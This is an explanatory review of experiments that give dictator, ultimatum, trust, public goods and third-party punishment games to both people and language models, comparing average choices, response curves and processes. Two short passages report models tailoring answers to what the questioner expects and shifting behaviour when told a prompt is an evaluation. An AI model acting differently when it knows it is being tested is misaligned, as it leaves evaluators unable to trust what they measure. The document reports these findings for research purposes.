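# Comparing moral cognition in people and artificial agents with the same behavioural experiments

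## Experiments that people and artificial agents can both take

Moral cognition is the thinking that goes into judging acts right or wrong and into choosing between one's own interest and someone else's. Psychologists and economists study it with paradigms, which are standard experimental tasks with fixed rules, choices and measures that let many laboratories compare their results. In typical paradigms, a person decides how to split money with a stranger, whether to pay to punish a cheat, or whether to give up a reward so that someone else gets help. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also given these tasks to artificial agents, which are systems that choose actions in an environment. Most of the agents in this research are large language models, which developers train first to continue text and then to behave as assistants.

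The simplest of the tasks is the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money with another, who has no say. A student taking it in a university laboratory might read on a screen that she has 100 dollars, that a participant she will never meet has nothing, and that she may give away any amount. If she types 30, she is paid 70. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave much the same choice to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. They told the model it had 100 dollars and asked how much it would transfer to an anonymous recipient, but no money was paid. They calculated the transfer from the ten most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) rather than from a written reply. They kept the tokens that were valid transfers between 0 and 100 and averaged the amounts, weighting each by its probability.

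A like-for-like comparison gives people and models the same choices, payoffs, information, practice and scoring, or equivalents that the researcher can justify. The choices behind the student's 30 and the model's number match well enough, but the scoring differs because the student made one decision and the model's figure is an average over answers it might have produced. The mean of many students would be a fairer counterpart. The stated payoffs are the same, but it is unclear what the model gains when it "keeps" 70 dollars. Practice is easier to equalise. In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) quizzed their models on the rules before play and corrected wrong answers with worked examples, much as an experimenter would with a confused participant.

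One way to match the human and model versions of an experiment is to generate both from a single document. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 258 experiments on everyday reasoning from 100 published papers. An AI agent drafts the document, a researcher checks it against the original study, and software then builds a web page for people and a prompt for models with the same instructions, stimuli and answer options. The team also reran 15 of the experiments with 521 new people to provide a benchmark for the models. The new participants' average answers fitted the original ones with an R² of 0.84 (the squared correlation, where 1 is a perfect fit), compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

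Participants given the same wording may still understand the task differently. *Thoughts about the dictator and trust game* reports that people perceived the same game in quite different ways, and that their perceptions also depended on the order of the games. One student might see the dictator game as a test of character and another might see it as a windfall, while a language model may well respond to it as it would to an exam question about fairness.

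### Judgement, choice and process

In *Morality*, Barrett (2026) distinguishes the normative sense of the word, which concerns what actually is good or bad, from the descriptive sense, which concerns what people consider good or bad and how this affects what they do. The experiments study morality in the descriptive sense. For example, an experimenter can record that a student gave away 30 dollars without taking a position on whether she should have given 50.

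Moral cognition, as these studies use the term, includes judgements, choices and the processes behind them. In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) defines moral judgements as evaluations that a perceiver makes in response to the violation of a moral norm, such as "that was wrong" or "she is to blame". A moral choice is a choice between courses of action to which moral norms apply. In *Modern Moral Psychology*, Malle and Robbins (2025) hold that judgements and choices take the same norms into account but rest on distinct processes, so a conclusion about one may not hold for the other. For example, a person can condemn meanness and still keep the 100 dollars. The distinction is easy to miss with language models because they produce both verdicts and actions as text.

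The process behind a choice is harder to study than the choice itself. In *Economic Games*, Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues (2021) treat a choice in a game as the direct expression of a preference, and what produced that preference as a separate question. A dictator who keeps everything may want the money, may want to finish ahead of the other player, or may want the other player to have nothing. A second game, the generosity game, can help separate these motives. The experimenter fixes the dictator's payment in advance, and the dictator decides only how much the recipient gets. A player who keeps all the money in the dictator game but gives the recipient the maximum in the generosity game was presumably greedy and bore no ill will. Zhang and colleagues point out that most work on language models' social preferences examines only their output.

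### How a language model becomes a subject

Researchers run these experiments on a language model mainly through the prompt, the text that gives the model its role, the rules and the question. The system prompt contains standing instructions such as "You are a helpful assistant", and the rest of the prompt states the task. The model usually chooses each token at random, weighted by probability, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and researchers collect many of them. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) wrote ten neutral wordings of the dictator game and ran each ten times, collecting up to 100 answers per model for every variant of the set-up. Because these answers all come from one model, they are not equivalent to single answers from 100 different people.

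The prompt may also assign a persona, a character or set of traits for the model to adopt. Zhang and colleagues used persona prompts that differed only in the word "generous" or "selfish", and switching to "selfish" cut the share the model gave by more than half. A persona can be as broad as "a person". *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026) compares a prompt that only describes the task with one that begins "You are simulating a human participant in a psychology experiment." Researchers can use the first prompt to observe how the model does the task and the second to observe how it imitates a person doing it. Either can be worth knowing, but a comparison has to settle on one.

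Some comparisons that use personas also match people and models only loosely. Ou and colleagues compared models instructed to play as selfish players with people classed as selfish because they had given away less than 5 of 50 units in a dictator game.

Before a model takes part in any of these experiments, developers commonly train it on human ratings of its replies. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer that raters like. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025), a methodological guide, notes that the choice between a model with this training and one without it can fundamentally alter the results. A model that splits the money evenly may do so because raters liked that kind of answer.

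### Three levels of likeness

Once both sets of answers are in, they can resemble each other at three levels:

- **Equal average rates.** People and models make the choice equally often, or give the same share on average.
- **Similar response curves.** A response curve shows how the rate of a choice changes as the experimenter varies one feature of the task, such as its cost or the unfairness of an offer. Here the two curves have the same shape.
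- **Similar processes.** The same kind of working turns the situation into the choice.

Subjects with the same process and the same inputs have the same curve, and subjects with the same curve have the same average over the conditions tested. But subjects with the same average may have different curves, and subjects with the same curve may have different processes or inputs. In the following invented example, 50 students and a language model play the dictator game with three different sums.

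| Sum to divide | Average share the students give | Average share the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dollars | 40% | 20% |
| 100 dollars | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 dollars | 20% | 40% |
| All three | 30% | 30% |

A study that reported only the bottom row, or used only the 100-dollar version, would find the students and the model alike. Yet as the sum grows, the students give a smaller share and the model gives a larger one. Anyone who used the model to predict what students would do with 10,000 dollars would wrongly expect them to become more generous. The example is invented but plausible. Einwiller and colleagues note that people tend to give a smaller share as the sum grows, whereas Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash shifted towards giving more.

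Averages can also hide how answers are distributed. *General Social Agents* (2025) includes six dictator games in which the player chooses between two fixed divisions, "Left" and "Right". People split between the two in every game except one, where "Right" was plainly better, while the baseline model strongly favoured "Right" in nearly all six. Wu and colleagues therefore score the fit of the averages and the fit of the whole distribution separately. A model's repeated answers vary so little that, for the second score, the researchers had to ask each model to state a distribution directly.

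Even two matching curves would not show that the same process produced them. A model that gives generously may have learned a general pattern for social decisions, or it may be responding to cues peculiar to one game. To investigate, Zhang and colleagues looked for internal features, recurring patterns in the model's activity, that differed between the "generous" and "selfish" prompts. They then kept the text of one prompt but set those features to the values they had under the other. The amount the model gave changed in the expected direction, and a related adjustment also shifted choices in the ultimatum, trust and public goods games. This is decent evidence that one small model reuses some of the same internal processing across games. It does not yet show whether people have anything similar, and the researchers warn that their labels for the features do not establish a human-like process.

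### The main paradigms

The money games measure what economists call social preferences. Camerer and Fehr define these in *Measuring Social Norms and Preferences Using Experimental Games* as how people rank different allocations of material payoffs to themselves and others. Most of these games need only a line of explanation, but the trust game needs more.

In the version that Ou and colleagues used, a sender and a receiver start with 12 points each. The sender passes 0, 4, 8 or 12 points, and the experimenter triples that amount. The receiver can then return any number of their points. (In the standard version, the receiver can return only points from the tripled transfer.) If the sender passes *g* points and gets *r* back, the sender ends with 12 − *g* + *r* and the receiver with 12 + 3*g* − *r*. If the sender passes all 12, the receiver holds 48, and if the receiver then returns 24, both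 finish with twice what they started with. In a single round, the receiver gains nothing by returning points, so a purely self-interested receiver would keep them all, and a sender who foresaw this would pass none. The amount passed therefore serves as a measure of trust, although generosity and willingness to take risks also affect it, and the amount returned serves as a measure of trustworthiness.

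| Paradigm | What it measures in people | What the subject must have | How readily it transfers to an artificial agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dictator game:** one player divides a sum, and the other has no say | Concern for another when nothing can come back | A stake in the sum; a recipient who gains | The rules fit in a short prompt; the stake does not come with them |
| **Ultimatum game:** one player proposes a division; if the other rejects it, neither gets anything | Fairness and foresight in the proposer; readiness to lose money over an unfair offer in the responder | A stake; a partner who can refuse | Readily, if the prompt makes clear who or what the partner is |
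| **Trust game:** a sender passes points, which triple, and a receiver returns some | Trust in the sender; trustworthiness in the receiver | A stake; a partner; memory when there are several rounds | Readily for one round; over several, the agent needs a record of earlier moves |
| **Public goods game:** group members pay into a pool, which grows and is shared equally | Cooperation when free-riding pays | A stake; several partners; usually memory | With some work, since copies of one model make an odd group |
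| **Third-party punishment:** an onlooker pays to reduce the payoff of someone who treated a third person unfairly | Readiness to enforce a norm on another's behalf | Something of one's own to spend; a grasp of who wronged whom | The story transfers readily, the expense less so |
| **Costly helping:** the subject benefits another by giving up something it would otherwise keep or pursue | Readiness to put another's need before one's own goal | A goal or possession to give up; a recipient in need; often a body | Only after redesign, for instance with a task to interrupt or a simulated world |
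| **Moral dilemmas:** the subject reads of a conflict, such as killing one person to save several, and gives a verdict or a choice | Which considerations weigh most, such as outcomes, intentions or rules | Language; no stake in the usual written form | Most readily of all, though the model may have met the published version in training |

The experiments that transfer most easily from people to artificial agents tend to be those in which the human subject has least to lose. A written dilemma can be used as a prompt almost unchanged because the answer had no real consequences for the human subject. Paid games, by contrast, rely on real payoffs. As Thielmann and colleagues explain, anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but a player in a paid game has to give up money to look generous.

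Giving people and models comparable partners is also difficult. Ou and colleagues had each model play 30 single-round trust games against itself in one request, so the same system was both sender and receiver in the same conversation. Their human data came from 82 women in an earlier laboratory experiment. Wu and colleagues' shared format avoids such mismatches because it supports one-shot economic games but cannot yet run repeated games or interactions between several agents.

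## Dividing money: dictator and ultimatum games

People who play the dictator game give away about 28% of the money on average, according to a 2011 meta-analysis by the economist Christoph Engel. Einwiller and colleagues use this figure as their human benchmark. Zhang and Ortmann repeated Engel's analysis in *The effects of the take-option in dictator-game experiments* (2014) and found it robust except on the effect of letting dictators take money as well as give it.

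People offer more in the ultimatum game, where the second player can refuse, than in the dictator game. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers in 2004 and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders rejected about 16% of offers. When the sum was larger, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected less often. Researchers still compare models with these averages. For example, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) does so in an audit that also gives model responders a fixed series of offers.

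### The spread behind the averages

Dictators differ a great deal in how much they give. *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999) cites two dictator experiments from the 1990s. In one, about 20% of dictators gave nothing, 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. In the other, about 40% gave nothing, 40% gave half and 20% gave something in between. Almost nobody in either experiment gave more than half. Ultimatum offers vary less. In nearly every study, most offers are between 40% and 50% of the sum, with very few below 20% and almost none above half.

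Giving also depends heavily on the set-up. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, started both players with 5 dollars and gave the dictator another 5. In the baseline, dictators could give up to 5 dollars but couldn't take any. In other conditions they could also take money from the recipient, and in the last of these both players had earned their money by sorting a charity's mail for half an hour.

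| Condition | Dictators | Share who gave anything | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5, earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

Adding the option to take one dollar halved the proportion of dictators who gave, although they could still give any amount allowed in the baseline. Earning the money reduced taking, and two thirds of the dictators in that condition neither gave nor took.

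Anonymity also affects how much dictators give. List notes that dictators come close to pure self-interest in anonymous games with neutral instructions, but give substantially more when they learn something about the recipient. In one experiment that used earned money and a double-blind procedure, so that even the experimenter could not link a gift to a person, more than nine in ten dictators gave nothing. The 28% average therefore combines results from different set-ups as well as different people.

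### A formula for disliking inequality

Fehr and Schmidt proposed that some people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike them more when they are the ones behind. For two players, their formula is:

**U = own payoff − α × (disadvantage) − β × (advantage)**

U is the player's utility, which is higher for outcomes the player prefers. The disadvantage is how far the player is behind the other player, and the advantage is how far the player is ahead, so at least one is always zero. The weights α and β vary from person to person. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0, below 1 and no larger than α.

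Suppose a dictator has 100 units and gives *g* of them. As long as *g* is no more than 50, the dictator keeps 100 − *g* and is ahead by 100 − 2*g*, so:

U = 100 − *g* − β(100 − 2*g*)

Each extra unit the dictator gives lowers their own payoff by one unit and shrinks the gap by two, so utility changes by 2β − 1. If β is below 0.5, utility falls with each unit given and the best gift is 0, while if β is above 0.5, utility rises and the best gift is 50. At exactly 0.5, the dictator is indifferent between all gifts from 0 to 50. With β = 0.6, for instance, utility is 40 for giving nothing, 45.6 for giving 28 and 50 for giving half. With β = 0.25, the same gifts yield 75, 61 and 50.

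Each unit the dictator gives beyond half leaves them with less money and puts them further behind the recipient. This lowers their utility by 1 + 2α per unit, so no dictator in this model gives more than 50, whatever the weights.

An average of 28 could therefore come from a group in which 56% of people give half and 44% give nothing. A language model that always gave 28 would match that average without behaving like anyone in the group. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) contains a real example of this. People and two models could give up to 30 cents to a "Person X" who had reasoned in either a "Bayesian" way, from base rates, or an "egalitarian" way. The median human gift was 0 cents to the Bayesian and 15 to the egalitarian. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the same medians, but it gave the same amount every time within each condition. On a measure of separation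 between the two conditions, where 1 means no overlap, people scored 0.42 and Claude scored 1.

The formula predicts that dictators give either nothing or half, but many give something in between, and Fehr and Schmidt concede that the data clearly refute the prediction. They fix this by letting the dislike of being ahead grow faster than the gap. If the loss were, say, 0.005 times the square of the advantage, the best gift would be 25, because the first units given away would relieve most of the discomfort. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025) drops the linear version for the same reason. It also reports that the estimated weights differed widely among 136 subjects at Tilburg University. Under either version, a dictator never gives more than half, so a subject that gives away 60 or 70 must have some other motive, no interest in its own payoff, or a poor grasp of the game.

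The formula also explains why responders reject low offers. A responder offered a share *s* below half would be behind by 1 − 2*s*, and accepting is worthwhile only if *s* is at least α/(1 + 2α). That threshold is a quarter of the sum for α = 0.5 and a third for α = 1. It stays below half however large α is, so a proposer who offers an even split runs no risk of rejection.

### Models that give more than half

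*Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024), an early study of personas, found that assigning a model a human-like identity did not make it give as people do. More recent studies have mostly tested models without elaborate personas and varied the game instead.

Einwiller and colleagues gave the dictator game to eight models: DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. Besides their ten neutral wordings, they tried eight system prompts, eight amounts and eight units, including litres of water and kilograms of rice. Most models typically split the endowment evenly whatever the variation. When they didn't, they tended to give more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Qwen tended to keep more than the others did.

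The models also differed in how consistently they divided the money. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split, while Gemini gave far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", which is the same currency. It is hard to call Gemini's gift a preference about fairness if an abbreviation can change it so much. A longer system prompt taken from DeepSeek's own product made several models more generous, but Claude's system prompt did not. Einwiller and colleagues suggest that the even splits may come from biases in training, a lack of self-interest, or treating fairness as the safe answer, but acknowledge that these are difficult to tell apart.

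In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested six models on the ultimatum game with sums from 10 to 10,000 dollars. The prompt told the model either to play for itself or to advise a person, and the opponent was either a person or another AI. They ran each combination 50 times. In separate prompts, they asked for the lowest share the responder should accept.

| Model | Average offer as proposer | Average minimum as responder |
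|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Two of the six models offered more than half on average, which people almost never do. Offers varied even more between conditions. By the researchers' regression estimates, Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of a 10-dollar sum when it played for itself against another AI, and about 20% when it advised a person. Four of the models offered 7 to 27 percentage points more to a human responder than to an AI, while Gemma offered about 24 points less. As the sum grew, DeepSeek, Mistral and both Llama models offered a smaller share of it, as people do. GPT-5 mini's share hardly changed, and Gemma's average share rose.

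In many of the reasons the models gave, rejection is the main danger and a generous offer is the way to avoid it. Mistral, advising a person who faced an AI, recommended keeping 1 dollar and offering 9. If avoiding rejection was the real reason, this offer was more bad strategy than kindness, since even a very inequality-averse responder would accept an even split. But Araujo and Uhlig caution that a stated reason does not reliably show what produced an offer. In the dictator game, the recipient cannot reject the gift, so avoiding rejection cannot explain why some models in Einwiller and colleagues' study gave away more than half, unless the models had confused the two games.

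Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training on human feedback makes models overly accommodating. This is plausible, but their experiment does not test it because they did not compare any model before and after such training.

### Separating strategy from generosity

A proposer who offers 40% in the ultimatum game may be generous, or may expect the responder to reject a lower offer. The dictator game removes the second reason because the recipient cannot refuse. If the same subject plays both games under otherwise equal conditions, the amount it gives in the dictator game is an estimate of its generosity, and the extra amount it offers in the ultimatum game is an estimate of its caution about rejection.

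Fehr and Schmidt's figures show how large the strategic part of an offer can be. They assume that 30% of responders accept any offer, 30% insist on at least a quarter of the sum, 30% on at least a third and 10% on at least four ninths. A completely selfish proposer, who would give nothing as a dictator, does best against these responders by offering a third. Because 90% of them accept, the proposer earns 60% of the sum on average. Offering a quarter would earn only 45%, because 40% of responders would refuse.

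Results from a single game can mislead. *Social preferences across different populations* discusses field studies in which people with more exposure to markets made higher offers in the ultimatum game. These people also gave more in the dictator game, so the results do not show whether market exposure changes the role of fairness in ultimatum offers.

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, ran both games on ten models. They used five stakes from 20 to 200,000 rupees, told the model that it already had either 0 or 493 rupees, and asked for 150 answers in every condition. The table averages their results over the five stakes. (The paper's appendix lists the identifiers of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 for the models labelled GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, so those two labels may be wrong.)

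| Model | Dictator gift | Ultimatum offer | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3.3% | 18.8% | +15.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.4% | 37.4% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.1% | 45.3% | +11.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.1% | 24.9% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 3.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.0% | 36.7% | −4.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.8% | 1.5% | −5.3 |
| GPT-4o | 46.2% | 34.7% | −11.5 |
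| GPT-4 | 48.8% | 22.5% | −26.3 |
| Kimi K1.5 | 34.6% | 5.1% | −29.5 |

The first five models offered more when the other player could refuse. Opus 4.1 looks almost entirely strategic, since it gave very little in the dictator game but made a sizeable offer in the ultimatum game. GPT-5.1 gave a substantial amount in the dictator game and offered 11 points more in the ultimatum game. The last five models gave more when the other player could not refuse, which neither generosity nor caution explains. Polachek and colleagues conclude that these models do not understand the strategic side of the ultimatum game.

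The wording of the prompts could also explain the negative difference. Both prompts stated that the smallest offer would earn the model the most money, but the ultimatum version included a longer argument for this, which was that a responder who wants money should accept any positive amount. A model that followed this advice would offer less in the ultimatum game even if it understood the veto. Kimi K1.5 seems to have been very sensitive to such cues. Both prompts opened by asking for an answer "as if you are human", and when the researchers repeated that request at the end of the ultimatum prompt, Kimi K1.5's offers rose by about 30 points, roughly the whole gap between its two games. For half of the models, the negative difference is therefore weak evidence of a failure to understand.

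The human comparison needs similar care. It comes from a 2011 experiment by Andersen and colleagues in villages in Northeast India, where the largest stake was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages. The 458 proposers offered 19% on average, less than half the usual 40%, because the experimenters had worded the instructions to produce low offers. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 37% is far above the villagers' average and slightly below the usual one. The villagers played only the ultimatum game, so we can't compare the models' differences between the two games with theirs.

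The villagers' average offer fell from 24% to 12% as the stake rose from 20 to 20,000 rupees. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers also fell steadily, and they started at 6%. GPT-5.1's overall averages of 34% and 45% would be typical of people in most laboratories, but its dictator gifts fell from 46% at the smallest stake to 13% at 2,000 rupees, then rose to 47% at 200,000, a pattern not seen in people in these experiments.

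### Giving what the experimenter expects

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Polachek and colleagues reprint two examples from the ultimatum game. In both, the model mentions typical offers and rejection rates from published experiments. In one, it also guesses which answer the questioner expects: "Maybe the answer expected here is 1." It then alternates between the game-theoretic answer and the typical human answer before settling on 5 rupees out of 20.

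Critics of the dictator game have long suspected something similar of people. List describes an authority figure who hands a student money and then asks whether she would like to share it. Giving nothing is the most selfish choice available, so she seems to be expected to give something. When dictators can also take money from the other player, giving nothing becomes a moderate choice, and many more people make it. Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot account for this change. If giving 1 dollar is a dictator's best choice when taking is forbidden, it should still be better than giving nothing when taking is allowed, since neither outcome has changed. List concludes that people treat the available options as a clue to which social norm applies.

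Expectations do not explain everything, however. If dictators gave only because the set-up called for a gift, they should have taken as much as they could once it no longer did, but many did not. With earned money, 31 of List's 47 dictators left the other person's 5 dollars alone, although they could have taken it without ever meeting that person. This is good evidence against pure selfishness. It is weaker evidence that the 28% figure measures generosity, because respecting what someone has earned is different from giving them a present, and some dictators may have refrained from taking because they thought the experimenter would disapprove.

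For models, the expected answer is easy to identify. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), people rated how socially appropriate each possible gift in the dictator game was. Ratings rose from about −0.75 for giving nothing to about 0.78 for giving half, then fell for larger gifts. An even split was rated highest whether the dictator was a person or a language model.

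There is also direct evidence that models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a donation task in which models' own values bias their answers. The bias fell sharply in almost all models when the researchers added a note saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation. Without the note, most models showed little or no sign of recognising the test, so awareness of being tested may have only a small effect in ordinary experiments.

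Polachek and colleagues' prompts recommended the smallest possible gift, which accidentally tested whether the models were simply complying with expectations. Sonnet 4.5 still gave exactly half in every dictator game at three of the five stakes. It was clearly not following the prompt's advice, but it may have been following the general expectation that decent people share equally. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing, which fits the advice, so compliance with one expectation or the other could explain either model's answer.

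A better test would change the game so that the familiar answer no longer produces the fair outcome. Zhang and colleagues, who mainly studied the internal causes of giving, included a version in which the recipient gets four times what the dictator gives up. Equal payoffs then require a gift of 20 out of 100, so a model that still gives 50 is not equalising payoffs. List's taking option would be another good test, but none of the three studies of models' offers and gifts used it. A model that gave half whether or not it could also take would be behaving quite unlike the students in Maryland.

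## Contributing to a shared pool and paying to punish

In the public goods game, the points a player gives up benefit a whole group, and part of them comes back to the player. Four players each get 20 points and privately decide how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool pays 0.4 points to every player, including those who put nothing in. A player who contributes *c* points therefore ends the round with:

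**20 − *c* + 0.4 × (total contributions)**

If Ana contributes everything, Ben and Chloe each contribute half, and Dan contributes nothing, the pool holds 40 points and pays 16 to each player.

| Player | Contributes | Keeps | Gets from the pool | Ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Chloe | 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Dan | 0 | 20 | 16 | 36 |

Dan finishes with the most, 36 points. If he had contributed 10 points, the pool would have paid everyone 20, and he would have finished with 30. Whatever the others do, a player gets back only 0.4 of each point they contribute, so a player who cares only about their own total keeps everything. But each contributed point also pays 0.4 to each of the other three players, so the group gains 0.6 overall. Each player ends with 20 points if everyone keeps everything and 32 if everyone contributes everything.

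### What people do

People usually contribute about half of their points in the first round and less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) uses data from 96 people in St. Gallen who played this version for ten rounds, and their contributions fell by 0.91 points a round.

This is partly because many people are conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others do. When experimenters ask them how much they would contribute at each level of giving by the others, conditional cooperators typically add 0.5 to 0.7 points for every extra point the others give. If people give slightly less than others did, contributions fall over time. If everyone contributed nine tenths of the previous round's average, contributions would fall from 10 points to under 4 by round ten. In Bin Tareaf's simulation of conditional cooperators, contributions fell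 from 48% of the endowment to 7%.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter showed in 2000 that contributions rise when players can pay to punish each other. In a common version, players see what everyone contributed and can then spend 1 point to take 3 points from someone else. For the last round, Teo cites human contributions of 3.0 points without punishment and 15.2 with it.

A little punishment is enough to make free-riding unprofitable. A player who contributes nothing instead of 20 gains 12 points, so four punishment points from the rest of the group cancel the gain. But someone has to pay for those points, and every player would rather somebody else did, so punishing is itself a contribution to the group.

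### Groups made of one model

Teo gave the same game to six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, with four copies of one model in each group. On average, contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. The option to punish lowered last-round contributions by 0.3 to 2.3 points, but raised them by about 12 points in people. Contributions were also lower with punishment in four of the nine models where Bin Tareaf could compare the two conditions.

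The largest Qwen model did react to other players. When Teo told it what the others would contribute, it added between 0.47 and 0.70 points for each extra point they contributed, much as people do. Teo concludes that the models pick a response to the general type of game and then fail to update it as the rounds go by. Another possible explanation is that a group of copies has no free-rider. If all four players start at a similar level, a conditional cooperator has little reason to cut back. Adding a scripted free-rider would help separate the two explanations.

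At three of the six Qwen model sizes, players who contributed more received more punishment, although the largest model tended to punish low contributors. People sometimes punish high contributors too, partly because free-riders retaliate against those who punished them. The Qwen models showed almost no retaliation, and some punished high contributors in the first round, when there was no earlier punishment to retaliate against. Teo warns that this pattern changed with the wording of the prompt and that the software counted unreadable answers as no punishment.

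Other models reward more often than they punish. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, choosing each time between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the first group got 20 extra points, which they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of 20 points on average, almost the same as the 18.3 that people contributed in a similar 2006 experiment. But people punished 1.66 times for every reward, while Llama punished 0.06 times. Rewarding leaves the group with more points, since a reward moves one point from one member to another, while a punishment destroys four. It is less clear whether rewards would restrain a determined free-rider, because Llama's groups had none.

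The prompt can also determine much of the result. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), the instructions for a public goods game with punishment state that each model's "sole objective" is to maximise its own score. A model that keeps its points after reading this may just be following instructions. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues more generally that the experimenter sets the stakes in these simulations, so the outcomes largely follow from the payoffs. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left goals out of their prompts, so their results reveal more about what the models do by default.

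### Punishing on someone else's behalf

A player who punishes a free-rider in the public goods game has usually lost points because of them, and may profit if the free-rider contributes more in later rounds. In 2004, Fehr and Urs Fischbacher published a third-party punishment game that removes both motives. An onlooker watches one player divide money with another and can then pay to reduce the divider's payoff. The division doesn't affect the onlooker, who will not meet either player again.

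Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, adapted this game for 1,159 adults and 4,068 runs of language models. Player 1 and Player 2 jointly earn 30 points, and Player 1 proposes a split that Player 2 has to accept. The splits range from 15:15 to 20:10 in Player 1's favour. The subject, as Player 3, has 10 points and can pay 0 to 9 of them to reduce Player 1's payoff to zero without changing Player 2's.

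In the main experiment, 1,017 of the adults and 1,017 runs of each of four models faced all 60 combinations of split and price. Each run had a persona with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant. Because all 4,068 runs came from only four models, they amount to far fewer than 4,068 independent subjects.

People punished more often as the split became less fair and less often as the price of punishing rose. In the researchers' regression, moving about 1.7 points from Player 2 to Player 1 multiplied the estimated odds of punishment by 2.7, and raising the price by about 3 points cut them by slightly more than half.

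The models punished more than people overall, and their response curves had a different shape. Punishment jumped between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed roughly level up to 20:10. The models also responded less than people to the price of punishing, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the price rose.

The human curve is an average over a thousand people, so it would rise gradually even if each person had a sharp threshold, with some at 16:14 and others at 18:12 or 20:10. Runs of one model probably share a threshold, even with different personas. The contrast between the curves therefore doesn't establish that people weigh unfairness by degrees while models apply a rule. Individual response curves would show how much of the contrast comes from differences between people.

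The models' reaction to a 16:14 split is still striking, because punishment in this game can't make the two players more equal. It turns 16:14 into 0:14, so a subject that penalises a 2-point gap creates a 14-point gap. Even at 20:10, punishment leaves the gap at 10 points.

People also paid for punishment with real money, while the models had no money to lose. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the most expensive punishment cost a person about one US cent, but people were still sensitive to the price.

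The four models were GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. All are now old, and the most recent version dates from May 2025. There seems to be no published rerun with newer models, so it is unclear whether the jump at 16:14 persists in them.

### What the emotion ratings show

Liu and colleagues also asked whether emotion drives punishment. After seeing the split and again after choosing, subjects rated how pleasant and how intense their feelings were, each from −100 to 100. People clicked on a grid, while models wrote numbers. Models generally gave more extreme ratings than people, and in three of the four models, unpleasant feelings were more strongly correlated with punishment than they were in people. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.73 for o3-mini and −0.19 for people.

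To test whether rating their feelings caused people to punish more often, the researchers had 76 people make five choices without ratings, ten with them and five more without. People punished more often when they rated their feelings, and continued to punish more often than at the start after the ratings stopped. Another 66 people did simple sums instead of rating their feelings, and clicked the answers on the same kind of grid. Their punishment didn't change, so neither practice nor the clicking explains the increase in the first group. This is reasonable evidence that attending to their feelings made people more punitive.

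The models went through the 60 trials with and without ratings. All four punished more with ratings, and the increase was larger than in people for every model except o3-mini. The effect sizes are hard to compare because people saw much harsher splits in this experiment, with Player 2 getting 10% to 23% of the money, compared with 33% to 50% in the models' version.

More seriously, Liu and colleagues report the results of the arithmetic control only for people. Asking a model for any two numbers might have had some effect. Asking about its feelings might also have suggested that the split was something to be upset about, much as a dictator who is asked to share may infer that sharing is expected.

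Liu and colleagues argue that their manipulation rules out a link inherited from training text, and that the choices may come from an intermediate emotional state. The experiment doesn't support this, because training text contains many examples of people who say they are furious and then retaliate. Once a model has written −80 for its feelings, that number is part of the text it continues from, and punishment is a natural continuation. The rating may well cause the punishment in this way, without an intermediate emotional state.

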